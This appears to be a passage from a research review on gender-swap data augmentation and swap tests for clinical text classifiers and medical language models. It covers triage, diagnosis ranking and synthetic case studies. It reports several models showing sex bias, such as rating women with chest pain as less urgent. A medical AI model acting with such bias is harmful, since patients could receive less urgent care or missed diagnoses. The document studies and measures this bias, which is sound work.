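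For a classifier, the main danger is a disease that both sexes get at different rates. A disease that only one sex gets is less of a problem, because a note about it usually contains other clues to the patient's sex. Suppose 10 of the 20 women in the example have had a hysterectomy, and 2 of these 10 have the disease. Augmentation adds 10 impossible notes about men with hysterectomies, 2 of them with the disease. The model learns a risk of 20% for anyone who has had a hysterectomy, whatever the pronoun, which is correct for the real women. The impossible copies do little harm because notes about men with hysterectomies will rarely appear in practice.

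Apart from the gender words, the other 10 women's notes look just like those of the 80 men, and the two groups together have 6 cases in 90 notes. The model therefore gives these women a risk of 6.7%, which is even further from 20% than the pooled 8%. Nearly all the harm in this example comes from swapped notes that look believable, so a reviewer who deletes every one that looks wrong would leave the more serious problem in place.

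Outside medicine, leftover clues like these are usually unwelcome. *Prediction Sensitivity* (2022) notes that after augmentation, a classifier predicting income could still discriminate through a person's type of job. But in a medical note, such clues can preserve information the model needs to help the patient.

A model that generates text, by contrast, has to choose the words itself. Trained on augmented text, it learns to write "he had a hysterectomy" as readily as "she had a hysterectomy". That matters for software that drafts discharge summaries or writes practice cases for students.

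A generator also learns how often each condition affects men and women, and existing models are bad at this. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models each write 15,000 short cases covering 15 heart and blood vessel conditions. Men made up 90% of GPT-4's heart failure patients, compared with about 50% of real patients in the United States. GPT-4 had too many men in 14 of the 15 conditions. The newer GPT-4o had too many men in 11 and too many women in the other 4.

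Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, generated 140,000 synthetic records with seven openly available models. The records overstated the share of women among patients with diseases that mostly affect women, and showed mostly male patients for diseases that affect the sexes about equally. The larger models wrote more complete records but had stronger biases.

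Krieger and colleagues recommend counterfactual data augmentation as one of several remedies. If it worked perfectly, men would be half of the patients for every condition, which helps only when the true figure is closer to 50% than the model's figure is. The last column below assumes this result.

| Condition and model | Real share of men | Share of men in generated cases | Error now, in points | Error at 50%, in points |
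|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, GPT-4 | about 50% | 90.1% | about 40 | about 0 |
| Hypertension, Llama 2 13B | 52.2% | 95.7% | 43.5 | 2.2 |
| Heart attack, GPT-4o | about 61% | 92.7% | about 32 | about 11 |
| Multiple sclerosis, Qwen-14B | 24.2% | 2.7% | 21.5 | 25.8 |

Augmentation would almost completely correct the sex ratios for heart failure and hypertension. It would make the ratio for multiple sclerosis slightly less accurate, with too many men instead of too few. The ratio for lupus would be even further off, because men are only about 11% of real patients. A developer who knows the real proportions could aim for those instead of 50%.

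### Medical fact or recorded mistake?

In *Gender-sensitive word embeddings for healthcare*, Agmon, Gillis and colleagues (2022) argue that medical models should keep information about sex. They say gender "can and should be used" in diagnosing diseases and prescribing drugs. One of their examples is zolpidem, a sleeping pill that women clear more slowly than men, so it can affect their driving the next day. They also cite a US survey in which 4.8% of women and 8% of men had coronary heart disease. They think the problem is too little information about women. For example, women made up 51% of patients with liver cirrhosis at a large Israeli health provider, but only 30% of participants in clinical trials on the disease.

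They therefore gave research on women more weight by training word embeddings on 16,772 clinical trial summaries and repeating each summary up to 20 times, depending on how many women had taken part. A model then used the embeddings to predict which diseases tend to occur together in women. Its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.81 when every summary appeared once. Gains on two hospital tasks were smaller. For women, AUROC for predicting a return to intensive care rose from 0.67 to 0.69, and the error in predicted length of stay fell by about 1.5%.

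This is useful evidence that better data about women can improve predictions for women. It is weaker evidence against swapping, because Agmon and colleagues didn't compare their method with a swapped or gender-blind version. Some of the gain could also come from the repetition itself, which gives the embeddings more training. Predictions of length of stay improved slightly for men too.

Some of the calculators doctors use also take sex into account. Deb and colleagues screened 821 calculators on MDCalc, a popular medical website, and found 84 that ask for sex or gender. They judged that 28 of the 84 could have a high impact on care. But about nine in ten of the calculators don't ask for either, so sex is irrelevant to many medical questions. Including a patient's trait in an accepted formula also doesn't prove that the trait is relevant. Some older formulas for kidney function adjust for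 race, and the newer recommended ones don't.

The opposing view is that many recorded differences between men and women are partly due to mistakes. Doctors are less likely to refer women with chest pain to a heart specialist than men with similar symptoms, so some women with heart disease never get a diagnosis. A model trained on these records would learn that women have less heart disease, and its predictions could lead to fewer tests and even fewer diagnoses. The survey figures of 4.8% and 8% don't show how large this effect is, because they count only people who know they have the disease.

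Suppose that 10% of men and 10% of women in a clinic have a disease. Doctors find every case among 100 men but only half of the cases among 100 women, so the records show rates of 10% and 5%. Augmentation gives both sexes a risk of 7.5%, which halves the error for women but makes the men's risk too low. It partly corrects an injustice to women here, although it hid a real danger to them in the earlier example. The program can't distinguish the two situations because the data in both contain only a difference in recorded outcomes.

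Some evidence from medical images supports the worry about bias. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) found that models that encoded patients' age, race and sex more strongly had larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. The correlation was 0.59 for sex in models that detect a collapsed lung, and 0.82 for age in models that classify X-rays as normal or abnormal.

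A correlation doesn't show that the models miss disease because they encode sex or age. Parikh and colleagues point out that a model can reveal a patient's group just because the signs of disease differ between groups. But they agree that models sometimes use group membership as a shortcut, and that all their ordinary models encoded more information about it than accurate prediction needed. They recommend keeping only as much of this information as the prediction needs. This is a reasonable middle position, but someone has to work out how much that is.

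Both explanations may apply to the results in the second half of Krieger and colleagues' study. They changed the patient's gender in 50 real hospital notes and had GPT-4o list the ten most likely diagnoses for each version. It ranked the correct diagnosis significantly lower for women in 8 notes and lower for men in 3. The largest gap was for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, with an average rank of 9.1 for women and 6.2 for men. This condition is much more common in men, so a careful doctor might also consider it earlier for a man. In a note about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, GPT-4o ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for women, at 6.5 compared with 8.1 for men. That looks more like a known mistake, because doctors have often attributed women's heart symptoms to anxiety.

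### Who decides whether the answer should change?

One solution is to have people decide whether each pair of questions should get the same answer before they judge the model. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, wrote 123 pairs of medical questions that differ in a detail such as race, sex or location. Some pairs have the same ideal answer, since a patient's race, for example, shouldn't change the calculation of kidney function. Other pairs have different ideal answers, as when a new location changes which tropical disease is most likely. Reviewers first decided whether the ideal answers should differ, then whether the model's answers did, and only then whether the pair showed bias.

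Pfohl and colleagues tested Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model from Google, on these pairs and on 200 more written by a language model. When reviewers thought the ideal answers were the same, they reported more bias if the model's answers differed. When they thought the ideal answers should differ, reported bias had no clear relationship with how similar the model's answers were. A flip rate therefore means little until someone has separated the pairs that should get the same answer from those that should not.

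People don't always agree on whether the ideal answers to a pair of questions should differ. Specialists in health equity were more likely than physicians to say they should. They also reported bias in 18.3% of the hand-written pairs, compared with 12.7% for physicians, but with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that physicians may think first of biology and equity specialists of social conditions. The hand-written pairs came from only eight basic questions, so they cover a small part of medicine.

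Letting a language model decide when a patient's sex matters looks risky. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025) gave six models 117 diagnostic puzzles from a medical journal and asked whether the patient's gender was relevant to each diagnosis. They asked each question three times, telling the model it was a female doctor, a male doctor, or a doctor of unspecified gender. The doctor's gender should have made no difference, but Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer all three times in only 59% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 81%. Only GPT-4.1 exceeded 90%.

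Some answers were also illogical. When its own assigned gender was unspecified, GPT-4.1 judged the patient's gender necessary in 40% of the infectious disease cases but relevant in only 20%. Liu and colleagues did not have expert answers for comparison, and stronger models now exist. Still, these judgements are a poor basis for deciding which notes to swap, because they changed with the gender assigned to the model.

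Telling a model to be fair can make it less accurate when the correct answer depends on differences between groups. For *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote 16,000 questions, half requiring a model to treat groups differently and half requiring it to treat them the same. Instructions to avoid bias nearly always lowered scores on the questions that required different treatment. For example, a model might correctly answer that women are overrepresented in an occupation, then deny it after being told to be fair. The study left out medical questions, where confusing equal treatment with correct answers would be more dangerous.

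### A test for each label

Garg and colleagues advise excluding asymmetric pairs. As a shortcut for toxic comments, they proposed requiring equal scores only for comments that people had rated harmless. Medicine has no equally simple shortcut, but a developer can settle many cases by asking four questions in order.

1. **Does the label describe only what the note contains?** If the task is to find every drug that a note mentions, the answer survives the swap as long as the program leaves the drug names alone. If the label is a diagnosis, a treatment or a later event, go to the next question.
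2. **Would a well-informed clinician expect a different answer for the other sex, with everything else in the note unchanged?** Medical guidelines may answer this directly. Otherwise, compare outcomes for men and women with similar notes. If there are enough cases to rule out an important difference, keep the label.
3. **Does the difference remain when the outcome doesn't depend on a doctor's suspicion?** A blood test given to every patient is better evidence than a diagnosis that only some patients had the chance to receive. If the difference remains, don't copy the label to the swapped note.
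4. **Does the difference disappear with the better measurement?** Then the original labels are probably wrong for one sex, and the developer should correct them before considering any swap. If no better measurement exists, leave the note unswapped.

Answering the second question takes a lot of data. In the example with 100 notes, 4 of the 20 women had the disease, so women's true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Failing to find a difference in such a small group doesn't show that the sexes have the same risk.

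Whether it is safe to swap the patient's sex depends on the label the model predicts, not on the note. In the sentence about the 58-year-old with chest tightness, the swap is safe if the model is trained to find symptoms, but not if it is trained to predict heart disease. The table applies the four questions to some other labels.

| Label | Keep it after a swap? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The note mentions chest pain | Yes | The answer is in the text |
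| A possible broken wrist needs an X-ray | Yes | The patient's sex doesn't affect the decision |
| A haemoglobin of 12.4 g/dL is normal | No | It is normal for a woman but low for a man |
| A dose of zolpidem is suitable | No | Women clear the drug more slowly |
| A doctor diagnosed heart disease within a year | Not without better data | Both the true risk and the chance of a diagnosis may differ |
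| Anxiety caused a woman's chest pain | Check the original first | The recorded diagnosis may itself be a mistake |

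## What happened when models were trained on altered clinical notes?

The fullest experiment is in Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah (2023), *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on patient phenotyping*. They swapped gender words in intensive-care notes and trained classifiers to detect psychiatric conditions. Without swapped text in training, exchanging the gender words in a test note changed up to 14% of a classifier's answers. When the training data included swapped text, this fell to at most 2%. The method clearly worked, but the task lacked most of the difficulties in Mrs Jones's note. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated it on harder clinical text.

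### Gender in models of clinical language

Models learn gender associations from hospital notes much as they do from news. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, took a version of BERT trained on scientific papers and trained it further on about 2 million notes from MIMIC-III. They gave it sentences with the gender word left blank, such as "this is a 45 yo ___ with a pmh of diabetes" ("pmh" means past medical history), and compared the probabilities it assigned to male and female words.

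Before the extra training, the model significantly favoured one gender's words in two of eight topics. Afterwards it significantly favoured male words in seven, including addiction, heart disease and HIV. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the larger number of men in the notes. For example, high blood pressure affects men and women about equally, but 56% of the patients whose notes mentioned it were men. This can't be the whole explanation, because women were a slight majority of the patients with mental illness and the model still favoured male words for that topic.

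The associations don't always match medical statistics. In *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories*, Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues (2021) measured whether disease names lay closer to male or female words in two clinical embeddings. They call a bias "accurate" if it matches the real difference in prevalence, as when breast cancer lies closer to the female words, and "conflicting" if it doesn't. Depression lay closer to the male words in both embeddings, although doctors diagnose it more often in women. Antisocial personality disorder, which is more common in men, lay closer to the female words. Augmentation should weaken both accurate and conflicting biases.

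Newer models that write text have similar problems, which Krieger and colleagues found in cases GPT-4 invented. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) cites evidence that such cases also exaggerate racial differences.

### Six word pairs and four disorders

Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah tested whether such associations affect a classifier's answers. They used MIMIC-III notes that physicians and clinical researchers had labeled for 13 conditions, and chose four: depression, alcohol abuse, substance abuse, and other psychiatric disorders. Each label is based on what the note contains, so it stays correct when the pronouns are changed. For example, a note is positive for depression if it mentions a diagnosis, an antidepressant or an attempt at self-harm.

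The program looks up the embedding of every word in a note and averages them into one list of numbers. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, then learns to separate notes with the condition from notes without it. Sogancioglu and colleagues compared four sources of embeddings: Google News, biomedical abstracts (BioWordVec), the general version of BERT, and Clinical-BERT, which was trained on MIMIC-III notes. The first two give each word one fixed list of numbers, while the BERT models adjust the numbers to the surrounding words.

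The word-pair list has only six entries: he/she, man/woman, his/her, him/her, male/female, and "Sex: M"/"Sex: F". With these, the researchers prepared four versions of the training notes:

- **Original:** the notes as written.
- **Swapped:** every listed word replaced with its partner, and the original notes left out.
- **Neutralised:** "he", "she", "man" and "woman" replaced with "patient", the possessive and object pronouns with "its", and the other markers deleted.
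- **Augmented:** the original notes plus the swapped ones, which is counterfactual data augmentation.

The same swap test then compared each classifier's predictions on unaltered notes with its predictions on their swapped copies. The table gives the flip rates for depression and alcohol abuse. The last column gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the positive and negative classes.

| Condition and embedding | Original | Swapped | Neutralised | Augmented | F1, original → augmented |
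|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, news | 4% | 5% | 25% | 0% | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| Depression, BioWordVec | 1% | 2% | 3% | 0% | 0.69 → 0.72 |
| Depression, general BERT | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0.69 → 0.66 |
| Depression, Clinical-BERT | 1% | 1% | 7% | 1% | 0.67 → 0.70 |
| Alcohol abuse, news | 8% | 13% | 2% | 0% | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| Alcohol abuse, BioWordVec | 7% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0.75 → 0.70 |
| Alcohol abuse, general BERT | 14% | 11% | 3% | 1% | 0.72 → 0.70 |
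| Alcohol abuse, Clinical-BERT | 7% | 6% | 1% | 0% | 0.76 → 0.73 |

The largest improvement was for alcohol abuse with general BERT, where the original classifier's predictions differed within 30 of 210 pairs and the augmented classifier's within two or three. Across all 16 combinations of condition and embedding, the average flip rate fell from 4.6% to 0.4%. Two other kinds of classifier produced results consistent with these, so the effect doesn't depend on the support vector machine.

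Sogancioglu and colleagues conclude that augmentation doesn't reduce accuracy. That is true on average, but F1 rose in nine combinations and fell in seven. Almost all of the average gain came from the news embeddings, and F1 for alcohol abuse fell with the other three embeddings.

### Why augmentation beat neutralisation

The results for the two conditions differed because of the training data. For alcohol abuse, the training set had 10 positive notes about women and 50 about men, plus 50 negative notes about each. So 17% of the women's notes and 50% of the men's were positive, and a classifier could improve its guesses by using the pronoun. All four original classifiers were more likely to find alcohol abuse in the male version of a note. When the researchers trained on swapped notes alone, all four were more likely to find it in the female version. The imbalance in the data must therefore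 have caused most of the bias. Augmentation removes the imbalance by giving each sex 60 positive notes out of 160.

For depression, the researchers could balance the training set exactly, with 90 notes in each of the four groups, so the pronoun didn't help predict the label. The original flip rates were low. With two of the embeddings, the remaining bias didn't reverse after gender swapping. The classifier using news embeddings leaned towards women before and after the swap, and the one using BioWordVec leaned towards men, so the embeddings themselves are the likely source of this bias.

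Neutralisation improved the flip rate in seven of the eight combinations with unbalanced data (alcohol and substance abuse), but worsened it in six of the eight with balanced data. The overall average flip rate was 4.5%, almost the same as with no treatment.

It may seem odd that deleting gender words could make a classifier more sensitive to them. The averaging step suggests how this happens. Suppose a note has 200 words, 10 of which are "she". With fixed embeddings, changing them all to "he" moves the note's average by

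$$\bar{v}_{\text{he}} - \bar{v}_{\text{she}} = \frac{10}{200}\,(v_{\text{he}} - v_{\text{she}})$$

where $v$ is a word's embedding and $\bar{v}$ is the average for the note. The augmented training set is full of pairs that differ by a shift like this and have the same label, so the classifier learns to ignore it. A neutralised training set contains no such shifts. If the words typical of depression happen to lie on the "she" side of the embedding, the classifier will treat "she" as a mild sign of depression when it first meets the word in the test.

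The 25% figure shows that cleaning only the training text can backfire, but it is a poor guide to how neutralisation would work in a hospital, because developers could also neutralise the incoming notes. Both versions of each test note would then be identical, so the flip rate would be zero.

Neutral words can also carry associations. In *Assessing supervisor versus trainee viewpoints of entrustment through cognitive and affective lenses*, a classifier rated written feedback on medical trainees about 5 percentage points less positive with female pronouns than with male ones, and about 10 points less positive with gender-neutral pronouns.

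A small change in the model's estimate can cause a flip. Sogancioglu and colleagues give the example of a depressed patient whose note received a 51% probability of depression with female pronouns and 48% with male ones. The cut-off was 50%, so the model's answer changed. After augmentation, both versions received 51%. A change from 95% to 60% would not have counted as a flip, because both estimates are above the cut-off.

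### What the swap test could miss

The test used the same six pairs as the training data, so it favours augmentation, as Lu and colleagues' test did. It also leaves out many words that indicate a patient's sex. Swapping only these pairs would change the start of Mrs Jones's note to "Mrs Jones, 52F, here with his husband". A classifier could rely on "Mrs", "husband" or "hysterectomy" without raising the flip rate, because these words are the same in both versions.

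The program also removes digits and single characters from the notes before classifying them. This removes the "52F", but also haemoglobin results, so the experiment can't show how augmentation affects the use of laboratory values. It can't show much about anatomy or drug doses either, because identifying the four disorders seldom depends on them. The same annotated collection includes heart disease, which would have been a harder and more informative test.

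The small number of women is a more basic limitation. Only 3 of the 47 positive notes in the alcohol abuse test set were about women, as were 2 of the 15 for substance abuse. The swap test creates a female version of every note, so 44 of its 47 female notes on alcohol abuse are men's notes with the pronouns changed. If women describe their drinking differently, or staff write about it differently, the test would miss the difference.

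Testing whether the classifier detects alcohol abuse equally well in women would require many more real notes about women. With three patients, missing one lowers the detection rate from 100% to 67%. This matters in mental health because some models perform much worse for one sex. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes models for detecting anorexia from social media posts that missed the disorder in women many times more often than in men.

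Sogancioglu and colleagues consider the method well suited to clinicians' notes, which refer to the patient with explicit pronouns. They expect problems with social media posts, where people write about themselves and reveal their gender in less obvious ways, and with languages like Arabic that mark gender on verbs and adjectives. The MIMIC-III data agreement forbids publishing sentences from the notes, so readers can't check how often the swapped text makes sense.

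### Is the gender information gone?

Sogancioglu and colleagues also tried to check whether neutralisation had removed all signs of gender by training classifiers to guess the patient's gender from the notes in the depression set. They averaged the share of women and the share of men identified correctly, so random guessing would score about 0.50. Classifiers trained on the original notes scored between 0.91 and 0.98, while those trained on neutralised notes scored between 0.32 and 0.37, depending on the embedding. The researchers took this to mean that too little information remained for a model to learn any associations with gender.

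But scores this far below chance show that something in the notes was still related to gender, even though the classifiers had learned the relationship backwards. With 59 women and 152 men in the test notes, random guessing would usually score within about 8 points of 0.50, and all four scores were at least 13 points below 0.50. Because the question has two answers, reversing the answers of a classifier that is wrong about two-thirds of the time makes it right about two-thirds of the time. The worst score, 0.32, would become 0.68.

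The cause isn't clear, but the test notes may have contributed. The classifiers were trained on neutralised text but tested on original notes, which still contained "he" and "she". A better check would neutralise both sets and try several kinds of classifier. A score near 0.50 would then be good evidence that neutralising had removed the signs of gender, though a more powerful classifier might still find some.

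Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with a different method. While their model trained on clinical notes, a second network predicted the patient's gender from its embeddings, and the model learned to make those predictions fail. Yet a new classifier trained afterwards could still extract information about the patient's group. The method also did little to reduce gender differences in the model's results. Of 57 prediction tasks, 13 originally showed a significant difference between men and women in the share of true cases found, with 8 favouring men. After the adjustment, 9 still showed a significant difference.

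### Changing the writer instead of the patient

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Causal-structure Driven Augmentations for Text OOD Generalization*, changed the identity of the clinician who wrote the note, which is much easier to change than the patient's sex. Hospitals often send patients with a particular condition to the same few clinicians, so a model can learn to recognise those clinicians' writing styles instead of the condition. It will then do badly at a hospital with different staff.

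Ideally, the training data would include each note as every clinician would have written it. Feder and colleagues estimate these missing versions from pairs of similar patients. Suppose the same clinician wrote both the last progress note and the discharge summary for patient A. Patient B takes similar drugs, has similar laboratory results and had the same clinician for the progress note, but a second clinician, $c$, wrote B's discharge summary. The estimate of what $c$ would have written about A is

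$$\hat{x}_A(c) = x_{A,\text{pre}} + (x_B - x_{B,\text{pre}})$$

where $x$ stands for a patient's discharge summary and $x_{\text{pre}}$ for the earlier progress note. Economists use the same reasoning, called difference-in-differences, to estimate the effect of a policy. Each $x$ is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text, so the main experiments didn't produce any rewritten notes. A second version of the method has a large language model do the rewriting, using notes from matched cases as examples of the style.

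The matching guards against false medical content. For example, a clinician who mostly treats people with high blood pressure might always record the reading. A program imitating that clinician might treat the readings as part of the writing style and add an invented one to another patient's note.

Feder and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-III notes and tested them on notes from other hospitals. In finding medical conditions in the text, precision (the share of reported findings that are correct) rose by more than 7 percentage points, and recall (the share of true cases found) by more than 8. On a second task, spotting personal details left in a note, F1 rose from 66.9 to 71.9. There was little or no gain on new MIMIC-III notes, as expected if the benefit comes from relying less on local writing habits. Adding examples that a language model wrote without any matching helped much less at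 other hospitals and slightly lowered F1 on the second task.

These results are about accuracy in a new hospital, not fairness between groups, so they aren't evidence that swapping gender reduces bias. They show that altered clinical notes can be useful when the attribute doesn't affect the correct answer. For example, a different clinician would have described Mrs Jones in different words, but she would still have had fibroids and a hysterectomy.

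The data also contain better evidence about how a note would differ with another clinician than about how it would differ if the patient were of the other sex. Patients often change clinicians during a hospital stay, and the method uses those changes to estimate the effect of writing style. The same comparison is rarely possible for sex, which almost never changes during a stay. One could match a woman with a similar man, but the differences between their notes would reflect biology and treatment as well as wording.

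Rewriting a note to change its style can also remove medical content. Feder and colleagues give the example of a made-up note about a 58-year-old man with pneumonia. The language model's shorter version calls him "middle-aged" and leaves out his high blood pressure, shortness of breath and chest X-ray result. If the task were to find high blood pressure, the label copied from the original note would be wrong for the rewritten one.

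### Later training experiments

Since then, researchers have mostly trained models on altered medical questions and case descriptions, which are shorter and tidier than hospital notes. Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024) ran the experiment closest to the 2023 study. In *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on difficult cases from a medical journal. They first removed cases about pregnancy and women's health, which would have been the hardest to swap. They then wrote male, female and gender-neutral versions of each remaining case and added one of five ethnicities.

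Fine-tuning on 1,409 multiple-choice examples narrowed the accuracy gap between cases about men and cases about women from about 1.6 percentage points to 1.0. But accuracy on both was now lower than on the gender-neutral cases, by 3.5 points for men and 2.5 for women. Before fine-tuning, it had been slightly higher.

The differences in accuracy between ethnic groups grew. Relative to cases with no stated ethnicity, accuracy for Black patients went from 2.5 points higher to 2.4 points lower, while accuracy for Arab patients went from 1.0 point lower to 5.5 points higher. Benkirane and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model only with the original one, so some of these changes could come from the extra training itself. The results still show why it isn't enough to check only the attribute one hopes to fix.

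Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, trained four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,500 questions from the collection that Pfohl and colleagues released. A stronger model first answered each question without being told the patient's gender or race. A program then added these details to the question, and the model being trained answered it twice. The training rewarded whichever answer was closer in meaning to the stronger model's answer. Afterward, the four models' decisions about pain treatment, referrals and scans differed less between groups, and their accuracy on a separate set of biomedical questions didn't fall much.

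This method doesn't need a believable swapped note, but it still assumes that both patients should get the same answer. Poulain and colleagues say that someone must check the questions for justified differences, such as pregnancy complications. The program measures only how closely an answer matches the reference, so the answer it favours isn't necessarily the fairer of the two.

*EQPO* (2025) leaves the text unaltered and instead gives more weight to examples from under-represented groups when training models that read medical images and text. On one model, this reduced the largest gap in F1 between groups by 43% compared with a standard training method. Because the text isn't altered, the method doesn't create impossible patients, but it can't correct a label that is wrong for one group.

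Outside medicine, researchers are still training on swapped pairs. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) finds that ordinary post-training makes a model more helpful but more sensitive to irrelevant personal details. Comparing the model's responses to both versions of a prompt during training reduced this sensitivity and kept most of the gain in helpfulness. The study also found that tests with fixed answer options miss differences that appear only when a model writes freely. Sogancioglu and colleagues' classifiers could answer only yes or no, so a model that drafts whole notes would need a different test.

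## What do swap tests show about medical language models?

Swapping the gender words in a case description often changes a medical language model's answer. But rewording the description without changing the patient can change the answer about as often, so the frequency of changes alone is weak evidence of gender bias. Tests that check whether the changes favour one sex give better evidence.

Researchers have run swap tests on triage decisions, exam questions and summaries of English care records. The same test can show whether training on swapped text has worked, and Sogancioglu and colleagues used it to judge their classifiers. Any weakness in the test therefore also weakens the case for the training method.

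### Five models as triage nurses

*EQUITRIAGE*, from May 2026, covers five models and 9,368 short case descriptions, which the researchers built from emergency visits to a Boston hospital. Each lists a first name, age, gender, main complaint, vital signs and medications. The hospital database contains no names, so the researchers chose each first name to suit the patient's recorded gender and race. The models had to rate each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

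For 9,346 of the descriptions, the researchers made a second version with the other gender and a new name, and kept everything else the same. They left the other 22 unpaired because the complaint involved pregnancy or an organ such as the ovaries or prostate. The number is so small partly because they had already removed 4,577 obstetric visits from the pool, and because triage records contain little about a patient's history. They chose the 22 based on the complaint, so a patient whose gender was swapped from female to male could still have oestradiol on his medication list.

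The table shows the results with an ordinary prompt. The ratio is the number of flips that made the female version less urgent, divided by the number that made the male version less urgent. A ratio of 1 means the flips favoured neither sex.

| Model | Flip rate, gender and name swapped | Ratio | Flip rate with name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
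| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

DeepSeek and Gemini rated women as less urgent significantly more often than men. DeepSeek had about 765 flips against women and 355 against men. The gap was widest for chest pain, where 91 of DeepSeek's flips went against women and 10 against men. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was nearly five to one. Its overall ratio rose with age, from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those 65 and over. Nemotron rated men as less urgent very slightly more often than women, and the other two models showed no clear difference in either direction.

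Comparing groups would not have revealed DeepSeek's bias. Among patients it placed at the same level, the shares of women and men later admitted to hospital differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

Changing the prompt did not reliably help. An instruction to ignore demographic details lowered Gemini's ratio to 1.10, but it raised Mistral's flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3% and GPT-4.1-Nano's from 9.9% to 38.1%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the flip rates of four models to between 47% and 64%. Gemini's flip rate barely changed, but only because the model now put 93% of patients in the most urgent category.

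### How much of this is noise?

Language models can give different answers to the same question, even at settings meant to prevent it. The researchers therefore ran 500 descriptions through Gemini twice. The answers differed in two of the 499 usable pairs, a noise level of 0.4%. They didn't run this check on the other four models.

The last column of the table gives a rough substitute. For that test, the researchers removed the name, age and gender from both versions of each description and made the pronouns neutral. The two versions should then be identical, so any flip is noise. Gemini's flip rate of 0.5% is consistent with its repeat test. But DeepSeek and Mistral flipped about as often on identical text as on swapped text, and Nemotron flipped more often on identical text.

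*EQUITRIAGE* treats this column as a test of whether hiding a patient's details reduces bias, and reports that hiding them does not lower the flip rate for these three models. A simpler explanation is that the models' answers are unstable whatever the text contains. The column only approximates the noise in the main test, because a model's answers may vary more when the patient's age is hidden.

This problem affects the ratio less, because random changes should go against men and women equally often. DeepSeek's ratio was 2.15 on the swapped text and 1.00 on the stripped text, which is good evidence of gender bias, unlike its 12% flip rate. Subtracting the flips against men from those against women leaves about 410 pairs, or 4.4% of the total, which is a better estimate of the size of the bias than 12%.

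The researchers also changed gender and name separately for two models. When they changed only the gender words, 11.0% of DeepSeek's answers flipped, with a ratio of 1.57. When they replaced the name with another of the same gender and race, such as Aaliyah for Keisha, 9.9% flipped, with a ratio of 1.02. Changing the name this way therefore flipped almost as many answers as changing the gender words, but in no particular direction.

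Gemini's results are harder to interpret. Changing only the gender words flipped 19.2% of its answers and changing only the name flipped 18.5%, both more than the 11.7% flipped by changing the two together. Neither change alone made Gemini rate women as less urgent overall, so the researchers concluded that its bias comes from the combination. A third extra test, which removed the name and gender but kept the age, flipped a similar 18.0%. However, the researchers ran the extra tests through a different online service from the main test, and apparently compared the answers with originals from the main test's service. The change of service could have caused many of these flips.

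That third test also gave DeepSeek a ratio of 1.25 when an original description was compared with a stripped one. The ratio fell to 1.00 once age was removed too, so the researchers inferred that age accounts for part of the bias. But the second ratio came from comparing two identical texts, which should give a ratio near 1 for any model.

### Other models, other directions

In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) used a small public sample from the same hospital database. They wrote 12 versions of each patient's record, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups, which gave 2,280 scenarios. Seven models then assigned triage levels.

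Sex made a significant difference in three of the models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet. All three rated women as more urgent than men, by an average of 0.11 to 0.27 of a level, whereas DeepSeek and Gemini did the opposite in *EQUITRIAGE*. Race mattered in five models, and some combinations of race and sex stood out. GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05, with lower numbers meaning more urgent.

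Lee and colleagues write that every model showed some significant bias, but their results show none for Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini. Step-by-step reasoning generally reduced the differences in their study, but it made most models less stable in *EQUITRIAGE*. The two studies used different models and prompts, and only one added names. Together they suggest that "medical language models undertriage women" is too broad a claim, and the direction of any bias has to be measured for each model.

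Neither study shows how much a doctor's judgement would change. To measure this, Gourabathina and colleagues asked ten physicians and five models the same questions about whether a patient could manage at home, should see a clinician in person, or needed a test or referral. Their 6,232 scenarios include original cases, versions with the patient's gender swapped or removed, and versions in which the patient sounds more emotional or less certain. Three physicians read each original case, and their majority answer counted as correct. No physician saw two versions of one case.

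Swapping or removing gender lowered the physicians' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on average. Llama-3.3-70B also lost 2.2 points, MedGemma-27B lost 3.3 and GPT-4o lost 3.4. Qwen2.5-32B lost 10.4 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 15.0, and these two of the five models account for most of the evidence that models are more sensitive to gender than physicians. Part of the physicians' small loss may come from the study design, because their own votes on the originals set the correct answers.

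A rewrite may change the medical facts by accident. To check for this, Gourabathina and colleagues looked only at cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. DeepSeek still lost 14.2 points and Qwen 13.0 across all four kinds of rewrite.

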